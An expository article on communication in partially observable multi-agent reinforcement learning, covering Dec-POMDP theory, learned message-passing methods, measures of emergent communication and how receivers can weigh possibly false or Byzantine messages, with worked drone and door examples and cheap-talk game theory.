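# Communication and Deceptive Messages in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Tasks

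## Why do agents that see only part of a situation need to communicate?

In a partially observable multi-agent task, several decision-makers act in the same environment, and each sees only some of the facts that determine which action is best. Examples include warehouse robots, cars that exchange sensor data, and groups of language-model programs that split up a job. Messages let these agents combine what they see, but an agent that acts on a report about something outside its view cannot directly check whether the report is true. Researchers have studied the subject in control theory, game theory and distributed computing, and more recently in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

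Suppose two drones search a burning building for one survivor. A large drone hovers outside with an infrared camera that shows whether the survivor is in the east or the west wing. A small drone can fly inside, but its battery lasts for only one trip. Its camera shows which of two doors is open but cannot see into either wing. Each drone is an *agent*, which means it receives observations and chooses actions. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The team gets a reward of 1 if the small drone reaches the survivor and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over one run of the task.

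If the survivor is equally likely to be in either wing and the drones have no radio, the small drone always finds the open door but picks the correct wing half the time, for an expected return of 0.5. If the large drone transmits "east" or "west" according to what its camera shows, the expected return rises to 1 without any added sensors. If the large drone transmits the opposite word and the small drone still acts on it, the small drone flies to the wrong wing every time and the return drops to 0, which is worse than having no radio.

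### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman obtained it by extending the single-agent model to several agents that share a reward (*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, 2013, first presented in 2000). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions.

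| Component | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the environment, including a starting state | Positions of the survivor and the drones, and which door is open |
| Aᵢ | The actions available to agent i | Hover, turn, fly through a door |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions | A gust may push a drone off course |
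| R | The reward, a single number for the whole team | 1 when the small drone reaches the survivor |
| Ωᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | An infrared image, or a view of the doors |
| O | The probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the resulting state | Smoke sometimes hides a door |
| T | The horizon, or number of time steps | Battery life |

A local policy maps the sequence of an agent's observations so far to an action. The whole sequence matters because an old observation may still carry information about a state that the agent cannot see now. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. Much current work gives later rewards less weight, so the team maximises the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor.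 *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) uses this form.

Agents can sometimes learn about each other without any messages. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first published in 2004) describes two robots that try to meet on a grid although neither can see the other. If some squares have room for only one robot, a robot on one of those squares at least knows that its partner is not there.

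To model explicit messages, Goldman and Zilberstein add an alphabet Σ, which includes a null message for silence, and a cost for each message. Each agent has one policy for acting and another for sending messages, and both take as input the agent's own observations and the messages it has received. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) specifies the order of events within a time step. Each agent receives its observation, updates its estimate of the state and chooses a message. It then receives the other agents' messages, updates its estimate again and chooses an action. Messages in this model do not directly affect the environment, and their direct contribution to the reward is zero or negative, so they are valuable only if they change what teammates do after receiving them.

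Learning systems have much the same structure. In the notation of Jo and colleagues, agent i computes a utility Qⁱ(τⁱ, aⁱ, mⁱ), an estimate of how good action aⁱ is given the agent's history τⁱ and the incoming message mⁱ. Changing mⁱ can change which action has the highest utility, so a false message can lead the agent to choose a worse action.

### What messages carry, and what fixes their meaning

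When the large drone sends "west", it reports an observation. It could instead announce an intention ("I will watch the south exit") or request an action ("take the left door"). Goldman and Zilberstein call an announced intention a commitment, because it constrains the sender's later actions, and a request an instruction, because it constrains the receiver. A report can be false, and the sender can break a commitment. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it can still send the small drone to the wrong wing.

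Goldman and Zilberstein proved that agents can do no better than exchange their observations if those observations together determine the state and every message reduces the reward by the same amount. After the exchange, each agent knows the whole state, so other messages would add nothing useful. The result fails when some messages reduce the reward more than others, because a robot may then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only its distance from a landmark.

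Designers can fix the vocabulary in advance, as in KQML, an early standard language for software agents. In learned communication, the form and meaning of the messages emerge from training. The messages are often lists of numbers with no dictionary to define them. A given list means "west" because the receiver has learned to fly west in response to it.

Most work of this kind trains the agents jointly and lets them act separately, which is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives. Goldman and Zilberstein justify the same division for planning on the grounds that members of a cooperative team can usually share everything before the task begins, even if sharing is limited during the task. Joint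 training teaches the receiver to interpret messages the way the sender encodes them, but it also makes the receiver dependent on the sender keeping the policy it had in training.

### Honest, corrupted and Byzantine senders

In game theory, *cheap talk* means messages that don't directly affect the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything. It is harmless in a team that shares one reward, because the sender loses whatever the receiver loses. Once their interests differ, no direct penalty discourages the sender from sending false messages.

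An *honest* sender transmits the message that the team's agreed or trained communication policy prescribes for its observations. The definition has to refer to a policy because a learned code has no public meaning to check a message against. An honest sender can still be wrong, for example if a fogged lens leads the large drone to report the wrong wing. A *corrupted* message differs from what an honest sender would have sent, either because the sender lied or because someone altered the message on the way, and the small drone cannot tell which happened.

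A *Byzantine* agent is a team member that may send or do anything, including saying one thing and doing another. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019; first published in 1982), which concerns computer components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the paper, generals surrounding a city communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned, oral messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Three generals therefore cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. A lieutenant who receives "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying.

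### Pooling what the team knows

Pynadath and Tambe proved that a team can do no better than to have every agent report exactly what it observes at every step, provided that sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and that messages arrive at once, without error, and have room for an agent's entire observation. Under any other policy, agents sometimes stay silent or lie, and the team has some expected return K. If the agents report everything instead, each of them has all the observations. Because the policies are common knowledge, each agent can then work out which messages the other policy would have produced and act as it would have acted on them. The team's expected return is again K, so full reporting is never worse than the other policy.

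A lie can be harmless in this proof. If the large drone always transmits the opposite of what it sees, and the small drone's policy accounts for this, the small drone reverses the message and the return is still 1, because the pair has only swapped two labels. A lie does harm only if the sender's policy differs from the one the receiver's policy was built to fit.

Once every agent has every observation, the team can plan as a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe convert the team's problem into a single-agent problem whose observations and actions are those of all the agents combined, and show that the same returns are achievable in both.

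### How hard it is to plan without pooling

Bernstein and colleagues showed how hard planning is for a team that cannot pool its observations. They proved that, for two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected return within a limited horizon is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. The worst cases very probably need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

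The number of possible policies illustrates this. Goldman and Zilberstein's formula gives an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations |A| to the power |Ω|ᵀ local policies over T steps. With four actions, two observations and five steps, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies, and adding a sixth step squares that number.

In the proof, the difficulty comes from the agents' inability to compare what they see. The environment picks two squares of a large grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent tiling of the grid. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty for every possible pair of squares only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. If they could tell each other their squares, they would need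 only two tiles that fit together.

A single agent with partial observations faces an easier problem than a team does because it can condense its history into a running estimate of the state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) links the extra difficulty of the team problem to the general lack of such an estimate. A teammate's next action depends on what that teammate has seen, which the agent does not know.

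Pynadath and Tambe worked out how communication changes the difficulty of these problems. Every entry below is complete for its class. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known exact methods for the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponential time.

| | Each agent sees the full state | Observations together reveal the state | Observations together still leave doubt |
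|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE |

If agents can send messages without penalty, the team's planning problem reduces to that of a single agent. That problem can still be very hard, and even the cases in P take longer to solve as the number of states grows, which may be enormous. If messages carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as it is without communication because, as Goldman and Zilberstein explain, the penalty may be so high that the best policy is to send no messages.

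These complexity classes measure how hard it is to plan, not how well the team performs. Pynadath and Tambe point out that switching off all the sensors would make planning easier, reducing it to NP, a class within PSPACE, but would presumably make the team perform worse.

When messages have a cost, practical systems use rules of thumb to decide whether to send them. In STEAM, a teamwork system, an agent announces that the team has reached its goal when τ·C_mt > C_c. Here τ is the probability that some teammates fail to notice, C_mt is the cost if they carry on, and C_c is the cost of the message. If τ is 0.2, C_mt is 10 and C_c is 1, the agent sends the message, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than 1. Pynadath and Tambe analysed STEAM and found that it tends to send too many messages in a significant range of task types.

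### When agents can learn what to share

Those results apply to planners that already have the model. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study agents that must learn both how to act and what to share. This problem is also intractable in general. It becomes manageable when the information structure (who knows what, and when) is quasi-classical, meaning that if one agent's actions influence another agent, the second already has the information the first acted on. Some routine sharing has to be in place before the agents learn to share more.

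Liu and colleagues' result requires further conditions. The team's joint observations must be informative enough to tell different beliefs about the state apart, even without any one agent's observations. Actions that don't affect the state must stay out of the shared information. Each agent must also choose which items to share using only common knowledge, because a choice that depends on private information becomes a signal and makes the problem hard again. If these conditions hold and the team's choice within a single step is easy to compute, their algorithm achieves a near-optimal return in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of routine sharing. Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential. This is a real improvement on NEXP, but few engineers could verify so many conditions for a fleet of drones.

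They also ran the algorithm on two small benchmarks, over ten steps and with 20 random seeds each. On Dectiger, the agents' average return was 3.31 without additional sharing, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01 per shared item (already subtracted) and 3.87 with full sharing. Even without additional sharing, the agents received each other's information one step late, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of communicating over not communicating at all. On Grid3x3, the average return was 0.15 with full sharing and 0.73 without additional sharing. More information cannot lower the best achievable return, because a team can ignore it, so the lower result must come from the policy that the algorithm found.

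All of this work assumes that agents send truthful messages. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an agent chooses which parts of its history to share but cannot make any up. In their analysis of STEAM and a similar system, Pynadath and Tambe require that an agent announce success only when it is certain, and they let its teammates accept the announcement at once. Better radios can make a real team's messages nearly free, instant and unlimited, but they don't ensure that the sender is truthful.

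## How do agents learn to communicate, and how much does it help?

Pynadath and Tambe proved that full reporting is never worse than silence, but their proof assumes that agents already know what a report means. Learning agents start without that knowledge. At the start of training, the large drone's neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) produces arbitrary signals, and the small drone's network reacts to them arbitrarily. The two drones have to learn a code and how to act on it at the same time.

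### Learning from reward and learning from the receiver's error

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two methods that much later work builds on. In one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), agents learn which messages to send by trial and error, just as they learn which physical actions to take. Each agent's network estimates the value of every physical action and, separately, of every message. The agent usually picks the highest-valued option of each kind, but occasionally picks a random one. The learning algorithm then moves the estimates for the chosen action and message towards the reward that followed.

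Suppose the large drone can send 0 or 1 and the small drone ignores both. The expected reward is 0.5 whatever the large drone sends, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Now suppose the small drone happens to fly west 60% of the time after a 1 and 40% of the time after a 0. When the survivor is in the west wing, the average reward is 0.6 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0, so the large drone starts to favour 1 for "west". Flying west after a 1 then earns a reward more often, and the small drone's slight tendency becomes a rule. If the small drone had started with the opposite tendency, 0 would have come to mean "west".

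Learning to communicate is hardest at the start. As Foerster and colleagues point out, a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns not to send that message again.

Their second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender more detailed feedback. During training, the output of the sender's network feeds directly into the receiver's network, and the message is a real number m instead of a bit. The receiver has an error L, the squared difference between the value it predicted for its action and the value that the later rewards imply. Because m is an input to that prediction, the algorithm can calculate how L would change if m were slightly larger. The chain rule then gives the effect of the sender's parameters θ:

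∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

The algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the receiver's error. A RIAL sender learns only how well its message worked, whereas a DIAL sender also learns which way to change the message.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the right action depends on two bits, one that only the sender sees and one that only the receiver sees. Before the agents agree on what messages mean, the wins and losses after each message cancel out, so RIAL's average correction to the sender is zero. DIAL's correction does not average to zero because it also depends on what the receiver saw and did.

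The direct connection exists only in training. Afterwards, the agents send bits, with a positive m becoming 1 and anything else becoming 0. To prepare for this rounding, the algorithm adds random noise to m during training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Noise blurs intermediate values most, so the sender learns to use two values that are far apart. Foerster and colleagues found this noise essential for successful training.

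One test of RIAL and DIAL was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through the position of a light switch. A visitor may declare that everyone has been there, which earns the team 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) and did much better than agents without communication. In DIAL's code, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, a single agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, and RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without communication. Sharing one network among all the agents helped both methods, and DIAL with a shared network learned best.

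In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit at a time over four steps. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

### Combining messages from several senders

An agent with many teammates also needs a way to combine their messages. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used an average. In their system, CommNet, each agent broadcasts its hidden state h, a list of numbers in which its network summarises what it has observed. With J agents, agent j receives

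cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j.

The average works for any number of senders, and error gradients can flow back through it as they do in DIAL. However, averaging gives an urgent warning the same weight as an irrelevant report. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the messages agents learned to send in a traffic task were close to zero, and suggest that agents learned to stay quiet unless they had something to add, since a shared channel becomes useless if every agent talks at once.

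*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the plain average with attention, which lets each receiver weight the senders differently. Each sender j transmits a key kⱼ, which describes the kind of information on offer, and a value vⱼ, the information itself (*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Receiver i computes a query qᵢ from its own hidden state. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If two senders score 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. The weights measure only relevance, so a false report of a car in the next square can score as highly as a true one. Attention also takes more computation because the system has to score every pair of agents (*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement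 Learning*, 2026).

Agents can also learn when to send messages. In IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar introduced in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), each agent has a gate that either transmits its message or blocks it. Gradients train the content of the messages, as in CommNet. The gate makes a yes-or-no choice, so the agent learns to use it from reward, as in RIAL. Each agent also has its own reward rather than a shared team reward. In a competitive version of a hunting game, predators learned to withhold information once they had reached the prey and no longer benefited from sharing it, though they did not lie.

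These three systems are now mainly points of reference. Jo and colleagues included none of them in their 2026 comparison of communication methods. They did include MASIA, in which agents compress incoming messages into a summary from which a network can reconstruct the true state, and MAIC, in which a message directly changes a teammate's estimate of how good an action is. Newer designs still use the older ideas. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) treats targeted communication as a standard option alongside broadcasting and fixed networks of neighbours. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box with no explicit measure of uncertainty, and proposes a gate based on the agents' beliefs.

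### Gains when every message is honest

The *communication gain* measures how much messages help. It is the *clean return*, the return when every message is honest, minus the *no-communication baseline*, the return of agents trained for the same task without messages. Many studies report success rates instead of returns, in which case the gain is the difference in success rates.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured such gains in three kinds of task. In a lever game, the program draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different one of five levers while seeing only its own identity number. In the traffic task, which Das and colleagues later used too, cars that see only the squares next to them must cross a junction without colliding. In the combat task, five agents fight five scripted opponents. The table converts Sukhbaatar and colleagues' failure rates into success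 rates, and their ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | Agents | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers: share of levers pulled | 5 | 59% | 94% (CommNet) |
| One junction, agents without memory | Up to 10 | 79.4 ± 14.1% | 97.8 ± 0.6% (CommNet) |
| One junction, agents with memory (LSTM) | Up to 10 | 90.6 ± 5.6% | 98.4 ± 1.0% (CommNet) |
| Four junctions | Up to 20 | 73.1 ± 6.0% | 77.5 ± 6.1% (CommNet) |
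| Four junctions, Das and colleagues | Up to 20 | 74.1 ± 3.9% | 97.1 ± 1.6% (TarMAC, two rounds) |
| Combat, agents without memory: wins | 5 | 34.2 ± 1.3% | 44.5 ± 13.4% (CommNet) |

Some of these gains depend on a weak baseline. Five agents that each pull a lever at random will pull 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the levers on average. The agents without messages did worse than this, and the gain over a silent team that guesses at random would be nearer 27 points than 35. Memory can also replace some messages, because a car that remembers where another car just was has less need for a message about it. At the single junction, giving the silent agents a memory raised their success rate by 11 points and reduced the gain from messages from about 18 points to 8.

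On the four junctions, CommNet's gain is smaller than the spread of either set of runs, so it is weak evidence that averaging helped. TarMAC's gain of 23 points is far larger than the spread. Most of it came from a second round of messages before each move, in which an agent can respond to what it has just heard. With one round, TarMAC reached only 84.6 ± 3.2%. Das and colleagues also found that extra rounds helped much more than longer messages.

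Two recent studies apply learned communication to the defence of computer networks. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, placed one defending agent in each subnet, or section, of a simulated network. The team loses reward when a scripted attacker captures a machine or a defender takes unnecessary measures. The researchers compared DIAL agents, which sent one-bit messages, with QMix agents, which sent none. QMix combines the agents' separate value estimates into one team value during training. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

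| Game | DIAL | QMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, monitoring detects 95% of threats | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| Small network, monitoring detects 50% | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| As above, and a message unlocks "analyse" | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
| As above, and agents can block traffic | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| As above, with ordinary users who cause false alarms | −18.4 ± 1.8 | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
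| Large network, agents can block traffic | −26.4 ± 1.5 | −43.4 ± 4.6 |

QMix did slightly better in the first two games, and DIAL did much better in the last three. The difference can't be attributed to communication alone, because QMix uses the state of the whole network in training, while each DIAL agent learns from its own subnet. From the third game onwards, receiving a message also allowed an agent to use "analyse", an investigative action that it could otherwise use only after detecting a threat itself, so even a message with no information would have given the receiver more options. To separate this effect from the effect of the information in the messages, one would need a team that could use "analyse" freely but could not send messages.

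In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026) tested a newer method, CommFormer, in the same simulator. CommFormer learns a graph of which agents may send messages to which others, with a cap on the number of links. A transformer, a network built around attention, then combines the information that arrives over those links and chooses the agents' actions one after another, so later choices can take earlier ones into account.

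With two defenders and six machines, CommFormer's mean reward in training was −6.54 ± 5.11, against −7.9 ± 14.39 for DIAL. The intervals overlap too much to establish that either final policy was better, and Popa and colleagues call the overall performance comparable, though CommFormer converged nearly four times faster. They didn't train a team without messages, so their results don't measure how much communication helps. Their logs do contain a clear example of a useful message. They added a firewall agent that could see only which subnets were blocked, so it couldn't detect threats itself. It blocked a subnet after a teammate detected a scan and alerted it.

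### When messages add little

Messages help little if agents can already see or infer what they need. In the traffic task, CommNet's advantage grew as the cars' field of view shrank, and cars that could see nothing around them still succeeded 90% of the time by exchanging messages. Jo and colleagues added a shared signal, trained to reconstruct the full state, to several algorithms that normally work without communication. In two StarCraft battles and a football exercise that don't depend on communication, the signal made little difference, and in some cases it lowered performance by adding noise.

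A poorly designed channel can do even more damage. In the combat task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a single network that connected every agent's observations to every agent's actions without CommNet's averaging. Agents controlled by this network won 17.7 ± 7.1% of battles, about half as many as agents with no communication.

Agents can also send informative messages that no other agent uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, from *positive listening*, where some message changes an agent's behaviour compared with an all-zero message. The team benefits from the content of messages only if both are present.

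One test for signalling is *speaker consistency*, which measures how much a message reveals about the sender's own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all actions a and messages m, and each p is a frequency observed over many games. SC is zero if the message and the action are independent. To test for listening, researchers have to intervene. They keep the receiver's observation fixed, replace the message, and see whether the receiver's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues turned this into a measure called the *causal influence of communication*. To test the small drone, researchers would show it the same two doors twice, once with "east" and once with "west", and compare where it flies.

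They then trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. Both agents could see all the possible rewards, which changed every round, and could exchange messages before acting. In games with two actions per agent, speaker consistency was 0.202 ± 0.040, so the messages seemed to announce what the sender would do. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency hardly changed, at 0.198 ± 0.038, even though the sender's messages could no longer affect the other agent. The intervention test suggested that messages rarely had much effect in the original pairs either. Causal influence was within 2% of the lowest value they measured in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

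The apparent signals were a by-product of the network's design. The same internal features produced both the action and the message, so when the actions differed, the messages tended to differ too. When Lowe and colleagues gave actions and messages separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action almost as well from the rewards alone.

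The no-communication baseline has to come from agents trained without messages. Lowe and colleagues warn against switching off the messages after training to see whether the return falls, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the messages never gave it any information. If agents trained without messages do worse than agents trained with a channel, the channel is helping. If they do equally well, the agents with the channel may still be communicating, because agents without one can sometimes coordinate just as well through a learned convention.

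Other researchers test for both properties with classifiers. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), four agents play a hunting game, and one classifier predicts an agent's action from the message it sent while another predicts it from the messages it received. Such tests are easy to run on recorded games, but the second classifier can also succeed if sender and receiver merely react to the same event, so it is weaker evidence of listening than an intervention. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, likewise treats high causal influence as the decisive sign that a receiver is listening.

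### What honest training teaches the receiver

Positive listening also makes an agent depend on honest senders. An agent that ignores its messages avoids being misled by them but gains nothing from them.

Ordinary training strengthens this dependence. Suppose the small drone has a microphone that indicates the correct wing 70% of the time, while the large drone's honest reports are always right. The two differ on 30% of training flights, and on those flights the small drone earns 1 by following the report and 0 by following the microphone. It therefore learns to follow the report whenever they differ. If someone later reverses every report, the drone will fly to the wrong wing every time and earn 0, while a drone trained without a radio would still average 0.7.

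Such training never rewards the receiver for doubting a message, because it never includes a case where doubt would have helped. DIAL goes further by adjusting the sender specifically to reduce the receiver's error. Because DIAL adds noise, the sender also learns to keep its two signals far apart. This makes them easier to read, but it doesn't help the receiver recognise a clear signal that is false.

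Agents depend most on messages where communication is most useful. In the last scenario that Popa and colleagues tested, each defender saw only one machine, and some defenders began to analyse and restore machines based solely on their teammates' reports. The designers wanted this behaviour when teammates are honest, but a corrupted message could trigger the same learned response and make a defender disrupt a healthy machine.

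## When should an agent act on a message that may be false?

An agent must choose between two doors. Only one is open, and it is equally likely to be either. The agent's own sensor picks the right door 70% of the time. A scout has seen both doors and tells the agent which one to take. If the agent always follows the scout, it succeeds 100% of the time with an honest scout and 0% of the time with one that always lies. If it ignores the scout and relies on its sensor, it succeeds 70% of the time in either case.

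### One scout

The agent could also follow the scout on some occasions and its sensor on others. If it follows the scout with probability x, its chance of success is

clean: 0.7 + 0.3x

attacked: 0.7 − 0.7x

where the attack is a scout that always lies. With x = 0.5, the agent succeeds 85% of the time when the scout is honest and 35% of the time when it lies. Each percentage point of clean success costs two and a third points of attacked success. A designer who wants at least 50% under attack has to keep x at or below 2/7, which limits clean success to 78.6%.

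Changing x only moves the agent along this line. To pick the best point on it, the agent needs to know how likely a lie is. Suppose the scout lies with a known probability p, regardless of what the agent's sensor shows. Always following the scout then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and following it part of the time succeeds with probability 0.7 + (0.3 − p)x. The best x is therefore 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above it. If p is above 0.7, the agent can do better by taking the door the scout did not name.

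The sensor is still informative when the agent follows the scout. If p is 0.1, the two disagree when the sensor is wrong and the scout is honest (probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) or when the sensor is right and the scout is lying (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The scout is right in about 79% of disagreements, compared with 90% of all cases, so the agent should still follow it, but with less confidence.

### Several scouts

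More scouts can remove the trade-off. Suppose three scouts report, each is right 90% of the time when honest, and their errors are independent. The agent takes the door that most of them name. If all three are honest, at least two must be right:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If one of them always lies, the other two must both be right, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The liar makes the messages less reliable, but both figures are higher than the sensor's 70%, so the agent should listen whether or not there is a liar in the group.

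When scouts are right only 80% of the time, the vote succeeds 89.6% of the time if all are honest and 64% of the time if one lies. With one liar, the agent would do better to ignore all the scouts. A single liar can make an otherwise useful vote harmful when scout accuracy is below the break-even point, which is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%.

A more cautious agent could follow the scouts only when all three agree and otherwise use its sensor, which is 70% accurate. With 80% accurate scouts, it succeeds 84.8% of the time when all are honest. If one scout lies, it can mislead the agent only when both honest scouts are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, so the success rate is 0.96 × 0.7, or 67.2%. Compared with the majority vote, the cautious rule lowers success by 4.8 points when all scouts are honest and raises it by 3.2 points when one lies. With 90% accurate scouts, the cautious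 rule does worse in both cases, succeeding 91.8% of the time against 97.2% for the majority vote when all are honest, and 69.3% against 81% when one lies.

These figures assume that the scouts make errors independently, and correlated errors can help or hurt. If the honest scouts all look through the same smoke and always make the same mistakes, clean success at 90% accuracy drops from 97.2% to 90%, because three reports contain no more information than one. Attacked success rises from 81% to 90%, because the two honest scouts always agree and outvote the liar. Correlated lying is much worse. If two scouts run the same software and an attacker can take over both at once, the liars have the majority and the agent always fails.

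If only one scout can see the doors, the agent has no other report to check and must decide as it would without cross-checking. This is a problem for designers because the information most worth sending is often information that nobody else has. The message ensemble, a defence that takes a vote over different subsets of the messages an agent receives, also depends on enough of the senders knowing the relevant facts.

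### Why correct beliefs protect a receiver

A receiver that knows how often, and in which situations, its senders lie cannot lose on average by having the option to listen. Let u(a) be the reward for action a, and let P(m) be the probability of receiving message m. For each message, the receiver works out the expected reward of every action and takes the best one. Then

Σ P(m) max E[u(a) | m] ≥ max Σ P(m) E[u(a) | m] = max E[u(a)]

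where the sums run over messages and each maximum is over actions. The right-hand side is the most the receiver could earn by ignoring messages. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the receiver is always free to take the same action whatever it hears. If the receiver has a sensor, the argument applies separately to each sensor reading.

In the door example, where p is the probability that the scout lies, the agent succeeds with probability 0.7 if it ignores the report, 1 − p if it follows it, and p if it reverses it. An agent that knows p can choose the best of the three. It succeeds 90% of the time whether the scout lies on one report in ten or nine in ten, because in the second case it reverses the report. When p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the scout.

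An agent can learn the right response to the scouts it trains with and still do badly when later scouts lie more or less often. If every scout in training is honest, the agent learns to follow every report. When it later meets a scout that lies 60% of the time, it succeeds only 40% of the time, whereas its own sensor would give 70%. An agent trained with scouts that lie half the time learns to ignore them and rely on its sensor. If it later works with an honest scout, it still succeeds 70% of the time, although following the scout would give 100%.

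The argument also assumes that the sender's policy doesn't depend on whether the receiver listens or has other sources. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes communication games in which senders reveal less when the receiver has other sources. In those games, more senders or better outside information can leave the receiver worse off. Adding a second scout is therefore guaranteed not to hurt the receiver only if the first scout doesn't change its reports in response.

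### Senders with interests of their own

So far p has been a given number. Game theory instead derives the sender's policy from the sender's goals. If a scout that wants the agent to fail lied every time, an agent that expected lies would take the other door. The scout does better to send reports unrelated to the truth, and the agent then does best to ignore them.

This outcome is a babbling equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver has no reason to listen. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that any cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has a babbling one, even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches babbling to a learned channel that agents ignore.

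In many conflicts, the sender's and receiver's interests differ only partly. Crawford and Sobel (1982) model this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In a simple example of their model, a corridor from 0 to 1 replaces the two doors. The open door is equally likely to be at any position x, which only the scout knows. The agent chooses a position y and loses (y − x)², so it wants to stop at the door. The scout loses (y − x − b)², so it wants the agent to stop a distance b past the door.

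If the agent believed every report, the scout would report x + b. An agent that expected this would subtract b, and the scout would then exaggerate more, so exact reporting is not stable. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the scout in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains x. The agent then goes to the middle of that interval. When x lies on the boundary between two intervals, the scout must be indifferent between the two reports, and in this example that makes each interval 4b longer than the one before it.

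With b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the agent goes to 0.15 or 0.65. If the door is at 0.3, the scout wants the agent at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both positions. A third interval would not fit, because the second and third would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long. Seven intervals fit when b = 0.01, but only one fits when b is 0.25 or more, and the scout then reveals nothing. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

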